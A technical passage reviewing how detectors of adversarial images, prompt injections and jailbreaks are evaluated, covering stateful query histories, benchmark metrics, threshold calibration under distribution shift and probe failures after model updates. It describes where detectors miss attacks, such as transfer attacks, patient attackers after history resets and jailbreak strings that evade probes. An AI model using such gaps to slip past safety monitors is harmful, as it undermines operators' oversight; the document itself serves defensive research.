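On YouTube videos, for example, Blacklight flagged 1.74% of about 554,000 frames, even after its developers had removed 33,227 duplicates. If each duplicate had also caused an alarm, the rate would have been about 7.3%. A different fingerprint, a common type of image hash designed to recognise edited copies of a picture, flagged 67% of the video frames.

False alarms also become more likely as the history grows. If two unrelated benign images match with probability *q*, a new image has roughly an *N* × *q* chance of matching one of *N* stored images. To keep the FPR at 0.1% with a million stored images, *q* must be no more than one in a billion. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the history every day or two, which limits *N* but lets a patient attacker start again.

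Some designs store less. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes a detector entered in a malware-detection contest that disqualified entries with an FPR above 1%. The detector kept only files already judged malicious in its history, because the organisers might submit the same harmless file more than once. As a result, an attacker's early attempts leave no trace if the detector judges them harmless.

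A looser similarity threshold catches attackers who space their queries further apart, but it also flags more natural images. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive a limit on this trade-off. In a simplified version, let *M* be the average distance between two natural images, and let the detector flag any pair closer than *τ*. By Markov's inequality, at most a share *M*/*τ* of natural pairs can be at least *τ* apart. Since 1 − FPR is the share of natural pairs that the detector does not flag,

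*τ* ≤ *M* / (1 − FPR)

The FPR here is per pair of images. Capping it limits *τ* and therefore how many attack queries the detector can catch. But raising the FPR from 0.1% to 1% relaxes this limit by less than 1%, so the formula gives the direction of the trade-off but not its practical size. In tests of two detectors on up to a million images, Hooda and colleagues found that detecting more attack queries always meant accepting more false positives.

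A second check can ease the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) use a loose threshold to flag runs of similar queries, then check how the model's class probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the probabilities follow a pattern over time. Frames from a surveillance video are also similar, but they aren't chosen in response to the model, so they shouldn't produce this pattern. The method detected up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

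A false positive rate of 6% is still far too high for automatic blocking where attacks are rare. The assumption about video may also fail in practice, because the model's probabilities may change steadily when a person walks steadily towards a camera, even without an attack.

Query histories offer no protection against an attacker who computes an adversarial example on a substitute model and sends only the finished image to the real one, because the real model receives a single query with no similar ones before it. Li and colleagues leave such attacks to other defences and argue that these attacks succeed less often. An operator who expects them still needs a detector that examines each image by itself.

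### Responses that do less harm

The right response to an alarm depends partly on how that response affects legitimate users. Banning an account turns one false positive into a lasting penalty, and an attacker with many accounts can switch to another. Li and colleagues therefore reject only the flagged query. Sending flagged questions to a less capable model, as Anthropic does for biology with Fable 5, is even milder.

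In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose answering a flagged query with the answer the model gave to the earlier, similar query. Their detector uses a version of the image model CLIP, trained to produce nearly the same summary for an image and its altered copies. Across seven attack methods and five image collections, it detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. After detection, an attacker who receives stored answers learns nothing about how the latest change affected the model.

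A legitimate user who receives a stored answer usually loses very little, because two nearly identical images normally have the same correct label. Suppose a detector flags 1.74% of video frames, as Blacklight did, and 1% of the flagged frames need a different label from the stored one. About 0.017% of all frames would then receive a wrong answer because of a false alarm. Wang and colleagues discuss the trade-off with false positives but do not report a measured false positive rate, so their tests do not show how often users would receive stored answers.

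The rare errors could still be serious. Two frames from a car's camera may be almost identical even though a traffic light has changed from green to red, and a stored answer would hide that change. The user would also not know that anything had gone wrong, whereas they would see that a query had been rejected. Stored answers therefore suit tasks such as sorting photographs better than tasks where a small difference between inputs can change what the user should do.

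## Which benchmark results can be compared?

Two detectors can be meaningfully ranked only if they were tested against the same attacks and had the same false-positive rate on the same benign inputs. Few published comparisons meet both conditions, and even results for a single detector can conflict. Xu and colleagues found that Feature Squeezing caught 84.5% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, at a false-positive rate of 4.9%. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tested it on the same dataset and measured an average AUROC of 0.40 with one image model and 0.46 with another, both worse than random scoring.

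Both results can be right because the attacks differed. With the first of these models, Feature Squeezing had an AUROC of 0.84 against the Carlini–Wagner method but only 0.13 to 0.25 against projected gradient descent. Carlini–Wagner changes are so small that the image stays close to its original class, and slight smoothing often restores the right label. Projected gradient descent can push an image so far into the wrong class that smoothing affects it less than it affects an ordinary photograph.

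### How the tests differ

Bhusal and colleagues' detector, PASA, adds random noise to an image and measures how much this changes the classifier's raw outputs and a map of each pixel's contribution to the decision. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 0.93 with one model and 0.80 with the other. The lower score is almost the same as the 0.79 of MagNet, an older detector that reconstructs each image and flags those it reconstructs badly.

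The near-tie between PASA and MagNet depends on the mix of attacks. The test ran three attack methods at every strength. Against the weakest versions, which changed pixel values by at most 8/255, PASA averaged 0.68 and MagNet 0.58. Against the strongest, which could change a pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, MagNet led by 0.94 to 0.88. A test with more strong attacks would have put MagNet ahead.

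Bhusal and colleagues set PASA's thresholds using only benign images, but they chose the amount of noise by checking which setting best separated benign images from attacks. They therefore tuned PASA with attack images that a real operator might not have, although they describe it as needing no knowledge of attacks.

A detector's overall false positive rate (FPR) may differ from the FPR chosen in validation. Bhusal and colleagues set PASA's thresholds for FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% on held-out benign inputs, but they give two incompatible descriptions of its final decision. In one, PASA flags an input if either measurement fails its test, and in the other it does so only if both fail. If each test has an FPR of 5%, the overall FPR could reach 10% under the first rule but could not exceed 5% under the second.

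False-positive targets also vary widely between papers. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, set the thresholds of their detector, SFAD, to reject 10% of clean images. SFAD passes the outputs of a classifier's last three layers to small extra networks, then uses their confidence and their agreement with the classifier to find attacks. It detected at least 89.8% of attacks from every method except projected gradient descent, for which it averaged at least 65%. Comparing these results directly with those of other detectors would allow Feature Squeezing, at its usual 5% target, half as many false alarms as SFAD, and VoteAlign, at 0.1%, a hundredth as many.

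Studies of prompt-injection detectors differ in further ways. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests linear probes and several ready-made filters on a large collection of public datasets. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares word-counting models, fine-tuned language models and combinations of the two on four test sets. The table compares the protocols of both studies with those of PASA, VoteAlign and PIDS-Bench (Shire and Kim's benchmark).

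| Study | Benign test inputs | Share of attacks | Failed attacks | How the threshold was set | FPR | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 100,000 photographs | 3% | Left out | On 50,000 other benign images | Target 0.1%, realised 0.027% | TPR |
| Bhusal and colleagues | 1,000 per attack, all correctly classified | 50% | Left out | On held-out benign inputs | Targets 1%, 5% and 10% | AUROC |
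| Shire and Kim | 1,848 ordinary prompts | 53% | Counted | Fixed at 0.5 | No target, realised 1.2% | F1 |
| Fomin | About 41,000 prompts and emails from all-benign datasets | 47% | Counted | Fixed at 0.5 | No target, realised 6.8% | AUROC |
| Akinrele and Gowda | 40 to 1,993 prompts per set | 50% to 73% | Counted | Best macro-F1 on validation data | Also TPR at 1%, 5% and 10% | Macro-F1 |

The two image studies count an attack only if it fools the classifier. The three prompt studies take the label from the original dataset, so a text labeled as an attack counts even if no language model would follow it.

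### Unequal false-positive rates

Fomin's results show how much a ranking can depend on the FPR. The probe uses the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 6.8% of benign inputs, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flags 0.4%. The last column gives the probe's results after Fomin raised its threshold to match Prompt Guard's FPR.

| Share of attacks caught | Prompt Guard 2, FPR 0.4% | Probe, FPR 6.8% | Probe, FPR 0.4% |
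|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Injections in outside material | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

The probe leads in three of the four categories when the FPRs differ, but in only one when they are equal. These figures contradict Fomin's claim, in the summary, that the probe beats filters including Prompt Guard on injections in outside material at a matched FPR. The claim holds for Llama Guard, Meta's filter for unsafe content. At an FPR of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% of those injections and Llama Guard caught 27.4%.

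Even a matched FPR applies only to one mixture of benign inputs. At the 0.5 threshold, the probe flagged 17.4% of emails in the Enron archive but only 0.4% of the questions and instructions in the Dolly dataset. The emails made up about a quarter of the inputs from all-benign datasets but caused 63% of the false alarms on those inputs. Without the emails, the same detector's FPR would have been 3.4% instead of 6.8%.

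### What each metric measures

The TPR at a fixed low FPR is the most direct measure of how many attacks a detector will catch if the operator lets it flag, say, one benign input in a thousand. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can rank two detectors in the opposite order. Suppose both are tested on 10,000 benign inputs and 100 attacks. Detector A scores every attack above 9,950 of the benign inputs but below the other 50. Detector B scores 80 attacks above every benign input and scatters the other 20 at random among them. A has the higher AUROC (0.995, against about 0.90 for B), but at an FPR of 0.1% it catches no attacks, while B catches at least 80.

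| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Partial AUROC up to an FPR of 1% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 0% | 80% |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 100% | 80% |

An FPR of 0.1% allows ten false alarms. Detector A would reach that limit without catching any attacks, because it ranks 50 benign inputs above all of them. At an FPR of 1%, it can flag those 50 inputs and still catch every attack. A has the higher AUROC because it fails only at FPRs below 0.5%, which cover just 0.5% of the graph.

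Partial AUROC keeps only the strip of the ROC graph up to a chosen FPR *f*:

partial AUROC = (area under the curve from 0 to *f*) / *f*

This equals the average TPR over that strip. It removes most of the irrelevant area but still depends on *f*. With *f* = 10%, Detector A would score 0.95 and B about 0.81, so A would again rank higher. Some software also rescales the area so that random guessing gets 0.5, which makes partial AUROCs from different papers hard to compare unless the papers include the formula.

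Readers can also use a partial AUROC to check other results. For their best detector, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, Shire and Kim report a partial AUROC of 0.850 up to an FPR of 10%, and a TPR of 98.4% at an FPR of 1%. A detector with that TPR must have a partial AUROC of at least 0.886 over the same range, so the two figures can't describe the same scores. They may come from different data or training runs.

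Akinrele and Gowda found a real case that resembles the constructed one. On their hardest test set, a simple model that counts words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.923, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa had 0.878. At an FPR of 1%, DeBERTa caught more attacks than the simple model (35% versus 23%), but at 10% the simple model caught more (75% versus 64%).

The result at 1% FPR is unreliable, however. The TPRs are averages over three training splits, and DeBERTa's had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The test set contains 339 benign prompts, so an FPR of 1% allows only three false alarms. Akinrele and Gowda also read the TPR off the ROC curve of the test set itself, so the threshold is already fitted to those 339 prompts. Their smallest test set cannot support any result at 1%, because it has only 40 benign prompts and a single false alarm makes the FPR 2.5%.

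F1 combines precision and TPR in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

F1 changes with the share of attacks in the test set because it includes precision. On a set that is half attacks, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. On BIPIA, one of the datasets in Fomin's collection, 95.3% of the samples are attacks, and the same detector would score 0.98. Macro-F1, which Akinrele and Gowda use, averages the F1 for detecting attacks and the F1 for detecting benign inputs. It penalises flagging everything, but it still depends on the share of attacks.

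Detectors with similar F1 scores can have very different false-positive rates. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector has an F1 of 0.988 and a smaller model, DistilBERT, has 0.983, but DistilBERT flags about twice as many benign prompts (2.5% compared with 1.2%). If one input in a thousand were an attack, DeBERTa's precision would fall to 0.070 and its F1 to about 0.13, while DistilBERT's precision would be only 0.038.

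F1 also depends on the threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares safety filters at a threshold of 0.5. On one dataset of model responses, the filter ShieldGemma 2B had an F1 of 0.26, although the area under its precision–recall curve, which averages over thresholds, was 0.91. It ranked unsafe responses well but gave too few of them a score above 0.5, so a lower threshold might have moved it far up the table.

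Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, also depends on the mixture, and its meaning can change from row to row. It equals the TPR on a dataset of only attacks and 1 − FPR on a dataset of only benign inputs. Fomin's average accuracy of 81.8% for the probe covers both kinds of dataset. Adding more benign question-and-answer prompts would raise this average, even if the probe caught no more attacks.

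### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers usually test a trained detector by holding out some prompts from each dataset and training on the rest. When Fomin tested the probe this way, with cross-validation, its AUROC was 0.996.

Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on all the others and tested it on the missing one. The AUROC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. With three other language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Results for single datasets could vary far more. The probe detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, which are hidden in tool outputs, with Llama-3.1-8B, but none with the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

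A likely reason for the gap is that the probe learns to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 test datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign inputs, so for those 11, identifying the dataset is enough to determine the label. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the language model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that seemed most tied to particular datasets barely changed the results, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the whole gap.

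Part of the drop may come from how Fomin pooled the scores. Each held-out dataset gets its scores from a differently trained probe, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Pooling cannot explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on the five datasets with a reasonable mixture of attacks and benign prompts.

Results for ready-made detectors vary just as much, even though evaluators don't need to train them. The table shows three studies' results for one such detector, ProtectAI v2.

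| Inputs | Study | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Benign* | | |
| General prompts and emails | Fomin | 4.2% |
| Security-related prompts from public collections | Shire and Kim | 8.3% |
| Tool outputs in simulated office tasks | Liu | 30.1% |
| Security-related prompts written for the benchmark | Shire and Kim | 41.0% |
| *Attacks* | | |
| Harmful requests | Fomin | 0.0% |
| Injections in outside material | Fomin | 8.0% |
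| Jailbreaks | Fomin | 73.6% |
| Ordinary test set of injections | Shire and Kim | 85.8% |
| Attempts to extract a password | Fomin | 100.0% |

Selective quoting of rows could make ProtectAI look excellent or useless. The 0% for harmful requests is partly a matter of definition, because these prompts openly ask for dangerous help without trying to override any instructions, and a prompt-injection detector need not flag them. The 8% for injections in outside material is a real weakness, because such a detector is meant to find those attacks.

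Deepset v2, another detector of the same type, errs in the opposite direction. It caught 99.8% of harmful requests and nearly all injections in outside material, but it also flagged 82.4% of benign inputs. On a set with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, a detector with those two rates would have an F1 of 0.71, hardly better than one that flags everything.

An operator can also use a general language model as the detector by asking it to judge each prompt. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of these instructions and tested each on the same 10,054 prompts.

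| Instructions to the judge | Injections caught | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions injections in outside material | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Mentioning the attack improved both error rates at once, so a stricter or looser threshold can't fully explain the differences. With the security-analyst instructions, the judge flagged 91.1% of the benign emails taken from BIPIA. A fifth version, which asked for reasoning first, produced no usable verdicts on attack prompts because the answers ended before giving one. A result for "a language-model judge" is therefore of little use without the exact instructions. The judge also answers only yes or no, so an evaluator who wants to compare it with another detector at the same FPR has to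 adjust the other detector.

### Difficult benign inputs

Of Shire and Kim's 1,472 harmless security-related prompts, 872 come from public collections and 600 were written for the benchmark. The choice of set can change which detector has the lower false positive rate. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2% of the public prompts, and a small version of Llama Guard flagged 23.7%. On the prompts written for the benchmark, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 22.3% and Llama Guard flagged 9.7%.

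The two parts also respond differently to training. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples with security wording to the training data of their DeBERTa detector. Its FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The new examples resembled the written prompts, so testing on the written prompts alone would have made the problem look almost solved.

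Choosing a better threshold did not help much. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. In one training run of DeBERTa, about a third of all the harmless security prompts scored above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to pass them would also miss many attacks. Across five training runs, the threshold with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the F1 scores were almost identical. A published threshold would therefore be of little use to anyone who retrains these detectors.

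Formatting also affects the false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim wrapped 333 of the harmless security prompts in JSON, DeBERTa flagged 72% of them. With an official-looking instruction in front, it flagged 92%. These transformations are artificial, and nobody knows how common such inputs are in real traffic.

NotInject is a smaller set of harmless prompts that deliberately contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Akinrele and Gowda combined 339 of them with 339 attacks to make their hardest test set. On that set, a version of ProtectAI packaged in the security toolkit LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at an FPR of 1% and 0.3% of them at an FPR of 5%. On a more conventional set of injections, it caught 33% at an FPR of 5%, more than any of the models Akinrele and Gowda had selected for comparison. The different benign prompts probably explain much of the gap, but the attacks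 also differed, so the two effects can't be separated.

Lek and colleagues report that their filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged nothing in NotInject, whereas three other filters flagged more prompts as the number of attack words rose. LLaDA-Guard compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", which may make it less sensitive to single words. But NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that never flagged anything would do equally well. Lek and colleagues also built LLaDA-Guard to detect harmful content rather than prompt injections. It flagged 12% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

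According to Shire and Kim, NotInject's developers warn that it may underestimate how often detectors flag realistic prompts. A low FPR on such a set shows that a detector tolerates the particular words chosen for the set. That FPR is most useful when reported with a TPR at the same threshold and an FPR on ordinary inputs.

### What a comparable result must state

- The benign inputs: their sources, their number, and whether the evaluator removed any, such as images that the classifier gets wrong.
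- The attacks: the methods, strengths and numbers, and whether failed attempts count.
- The threshold: which data set it, and whether anyone saw the test scores first.
- The target FPR and the realised FPR, with a confidence interval, overall and for each kind of benign input.
- The TPR for each attack family at that same threshold.
- The share of attacks in the test, if the result includes precision, F1 or accuracy.
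- Any overlap between training and test sources, including attacks used to choose settings.
- For a language-model judge, the model version and the full instructions.
- Whether the attackers knew about the detector.

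## Why do thresholds set in the laboratory fail on real traffic?

A threshold meets its target false-positive rate only on benign inputs like those in the calibration set. If real users write differently from the people who wrote the calibration prompts, or an image service begins to receive satellite pictures, benign scores can rise or fall, changing the share above the threshold. Calibration guarantees don't cover these shifts because they require a fixed benign distribution.

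### A small shift in the scores

Suppose benign scores in the laboratory follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attack scores follow the same curve centred on 4. A threshold of 2.33 gives the target false-positive rate of 1% and catches 95% of attacks. If benign inputs on the real service score 0.5 higher on average, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above their mean, and the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%. The detector still catches 95% of attacks, and its AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.993.

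False positives increase further if the real inputs are also more varied. The last column of the table shows the effect of the same shift with a standard deviation of 1.2.

| Target FPR | Realised FPR, mean 0.5 higher | Realised FPR, mean 0.5 higher and wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.5% |

The relative error grows as the target false-positive rate gets lower. The wider curve multiplies a 5% rate by about 3 and a 0.1% rate by about 15, so the error is worst at the low targets that rare attacks require.

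In the simpler case, raising the threshold by 0.5 would bring the FPR back to 1% but lower the TPR from 95% to 88%. No threshold can restore both rates, because benign inputs have moved closer to the attacks.

Real shifts can be far larger. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a filter that judges AI agents' replies by their similarity to other texts. A threshold that raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies flagged 7.8% of new harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another. Both the wording of the requests and the format of the source material had changed, so the test can't separate their effects. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because a threshold that raises no alarms on 192 harmless replies should have a false-positive rate below about 1.5%.

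### Curated prompts and real users

The most detailed test of this problem for jailbreak detectors is *Beyond AUROC*, in which Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on tidy, purpose-written prompts and then applied them to prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. They tested four detectors that look inside the language model:

- MTK finds the reference prompts closest to a new prompt at each layer of the model and records how benign and malicious ones are mixed. It flags prompts whose pattern across the layers is unusual.
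- GradSafe computes how the model's parameters would change if it trained on the prompt, and compares this with the changes that known safe and unsafe prompts produce.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs in the internal numbers that the model is inclined to refuse.
- The linear probe learns from 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts.

A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, served as a baseline. It uses a language model to measure how improbable stretches of the text are. Each detector ran on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

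The first threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) using 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of questions and instructions. MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. The table shows the FPRs on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
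| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that the chance error from using only 200 calibration prompts should rarely push the FPR above about 9%, but most of the results exceed that. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat instead of Dolly, the FPR was lower, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, the FPR was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations, and removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little.

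The thresholds for MTK and the linear probe failed partly because both methods had other Dolly prompts among their benign examples. New Dolly prompts closely resembled those examples and scored low, which set the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. A calibration set can be too similar to the training prompts even when it excludes them.

Training inputs can differ from real ones in length as well as wording. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that screen prompts to its Gemini model for requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did not generalize well to long ones, which are common in production.

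### What recalibration uncovered

Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average TPR on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier detection had depended on a threshold that also flagged almost a quarter of harmless prompts.

The average also hid large differences between attack families. The table shows MTK's results after recalibration for two of them. SAA adds a fixed template and a computed string of characters to a harmful request, while AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak templates.

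| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised FPR | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Average TPR, twelve families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |
| SAA: AUROC | 0.942 | 0.918 | 0.981 | 0.850 |
| SAA: TPR | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| AutoDAN: AUROC | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.925 | 0.961 |
| AutoDAN: TPR | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |

On Llama-2, nearly all SAA prompts score just below the threshold. When the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is 11 more false alarms among 500 test prompts, the TPR for SAA rises from 11.4% to 100%. A slightly different calibration sample could therefore have made the detector appear to catch every SAA prompt. The failure on Llama-3 is more stable.

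The published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed the computed strings and left the rest of each prompt unchanged, MTK caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the strings had been preventing detection.

At a 1% false-positive target, the highest average TPR of any internal detector was 41.6%, for the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK on the same model had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but its average TPR at this target was 17.4%. These figures are rough, since 1% of 500 benign test prompts is only five false alarms. Windowed perplexity had a poor average but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, because SAA's computed strings look nothing like ordinary text. It could therefore complement an internal detector.

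MTK's scores also depend on its 1,600 reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts resembling SAA attacks and recalibrated the threshold. On Llama-3, the TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the TPR for SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding examples of a missed attack can therefore make a detector worse, so operators who add them need to measure every family again.

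ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of a particular service. The attackers in these tests did not try to evade the detectors, so unusually capable attackers cannot explain the low true positive rates.

### From photographs to satellite images

Image detectors can fail in the same way. Wan and Yang took the detectors from their VoteAlign comparison, set each threshold on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a target false-positive rate of 0.5%, and applied it to collections of food, texture and satellite images. They then recalibrated on 3,000 benign images from each new collection. The satellite images gave the most extreme results.

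| Detector | FPR, ImageNet threshold | TPR, ImageNet threshold | FPR, satellite threshold | TPR, satellite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLID | 56.95% | 84.2% | 0.20% | 28.7% |
| Defend-CLIP | 0.00% | 8.9% | 0.45% | 52.5% |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.45% | 38.6% | 0.15% | 34.7% |
| TTP | 0.05% | 99.0% | 0.05% | 99.0% |
| VoteAlign | 0.00% | 100% | 0.00% | 100% |

GeoLID estimates how an image's internal features are arranged relative to those of nearby examples, layer by layer. It evidently treats satellite images as abnormal even when they haven't been attacked, and it flagged 1,139 of 2,000 benign ones (57%). Recalibration fixed the false alarms but reduced the number of successful attacks GeoLID caught from 85 of 101 to 29. The earlier true-positive rate of 84% was unimpressive, since flagging 57% of images at random would catch about 57% of attacks.

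Defend-CLIP, which compares an image's features at different noise levels, missed many attacks on satellite images when it used a threshold set on ImageNet. Satellite images scored lower, so the threshold was higher than it needed to be. Recalibrating it raised the true positive rate from 8.9% to 52.5%. An operator who watches only for false alarms would never notice these missed attacks.

TTP and VoteAlign needed no recalibration here, so a change in image type does not always matter. But their satellite results come from small samples. Zero false alarms in 2,000 images is consistent with an FPR of up to 0.15%. VoteAlign also flagged 0.25% of the benign textures.

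### Falcon on commercial services

Real services aren't the same as real traffic, and a detector can succeed on the former without a test on the latter. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, built Falcon for an outside company that checks images on behalf of a service's customers. It sees only the service's label and confidence for an image, and works in three steps:

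1. One network compresses the image and rebuilds it. The difference between the two versions is concentrated in fine detail, and in an adversarial example it includes much of the attacker's alteration.
2. A second network decides how strongly to add this difference back to the image as noise.
3. Falcon queries the service with the original and the noisy image. Its score rises if the label changes or the confidence shifts.

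Most adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, so noise in the right places changes their labels more easily than it changes the labels of ordinary images. Falcon trains only on clean images.

Shen and colleagues tested it on image services from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google, using four attack methods. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected between 78% and 96% of adversarial examples, with an average of 87%. Shen and colleagues summarise this as about 80%, near the bottom of the range. Feature Squeezing never detected more than 48% on the same services at the same false positive rate.

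In the one-million-input example, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% would produce 800 real alarms and 49,950 false ones a day. Precision would be 1.6%, so Falcon could select images for a further check but could not reasonably block them.

Even the 5% is uncertain, because the test used only 100 clean images from ImageNet. Five false alarms in 100 are consistent with an FPR from 1.6% to 11.3%, or between about 16,000 and 113,000 false alarms a day. Shen and colleagues also report exactly 5% for every service, which suggests that they chose the thresholds on the test images. If so, the experiment shows how well Falcon separates attacks from clean images on these services, but not whether a threshold set in advance would give the same FPR on new images. The ImageNet photographs also do not represent what the six companies' customers upload.

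Another of their tests did change the kind of image, training Falcon on one collection and testing it on another. The FPR was again set at 5%, so any mismatch between the collections appears as missed attacks. After training on small CIFAR-10 images, Falcon had a TPR of 85% on CIFAR-10, 59% on ImageNet and 6% on photographs of celebrities' faces, barely better than the 5% expected from flagging 5% of images at random.

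Shen and colleagues also attacked Falcon with full knowledge of how it works, using a standard research model in place of the commercial services. Attacks that altered only the parts of an image that matter most for its label lowered the TPR by at most 2.4 percentage points. Attacks optimised against Falcon and the classifier together lowered it more. When Falcon had trained on only some of the classifier's categories, as it would for a commercial service, the lowest TPR was 52%. In the one-million-input example, that would reduce precision to about 1%.

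### When the model changes

Scores can also change while the inputs stay the same. A probe computes its score from a language model's internal numbers, which change when the provider releases a new version. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set their thresholds for an FPR of 1%, and then replaced the underlying model without adjusting anything else.

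The FPR at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when Mistral-7B was updated from its base version to its instruction-following version, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. The TPR also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, but resetting the threshold to restore the 1% FPR reduced it to 35.1%.

Eight of those ten updates turned a base model into one trained to follow instructions, a larger change than a running service would normally make. Shire and Kim also tested four updates from one chat release to the next. The FPR stayed fairly steady after two of these and more than doubled after one. After the fourth, the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

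The changes behaved much like the bell curves above. The new mean and standard deviation of the benign scores explained the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons. The mean alone did so in 73.0%.

An operator who has stored the benign calibration prompts can easily find this failure by running them through the new model and counting how many score above the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, this check caught 93.6% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and gave a false alarm in 11.4% of the others. A check based on falls in AUROC caught 1.9% of those same doubled or halved cases. Resetting the threshold using 1,000 stored prompts brought the average FPR to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it.

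A company with many customers has to reset every threshold that any of them might use. Berlin's method does so by refitting the conversion to its fixed scale for each release. It sorts the benign scores of the new model and gives the *k*-th highest of *n* scores an estimated FPR of

(*k* − 0.3175) / (*n* + 0.365)

With 50,000 benign scores, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% is just below the 50th-highest score. The conversion maps that threshold to 0.5 and interpolates linearly between observed scores. Suppose the 50th-highest benign score is 0.62 for the old model and 0.81 for the new one. A customer who blocks everything above 0.5 on the converted scale still blocks about one benign request in 1,000 after the update.

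Raw scores can map very unevenly to false-positive rates (FPRs). In Berlin's test on card payments, the raw thresholds for FPRs of 1% and 0.1% were 0.0036 and 0.0207, but the threshold for 0.01% was 0.9993. A customer who chose a raw threshold of 0.5 would have little idea what FPR to expect, even before an update.

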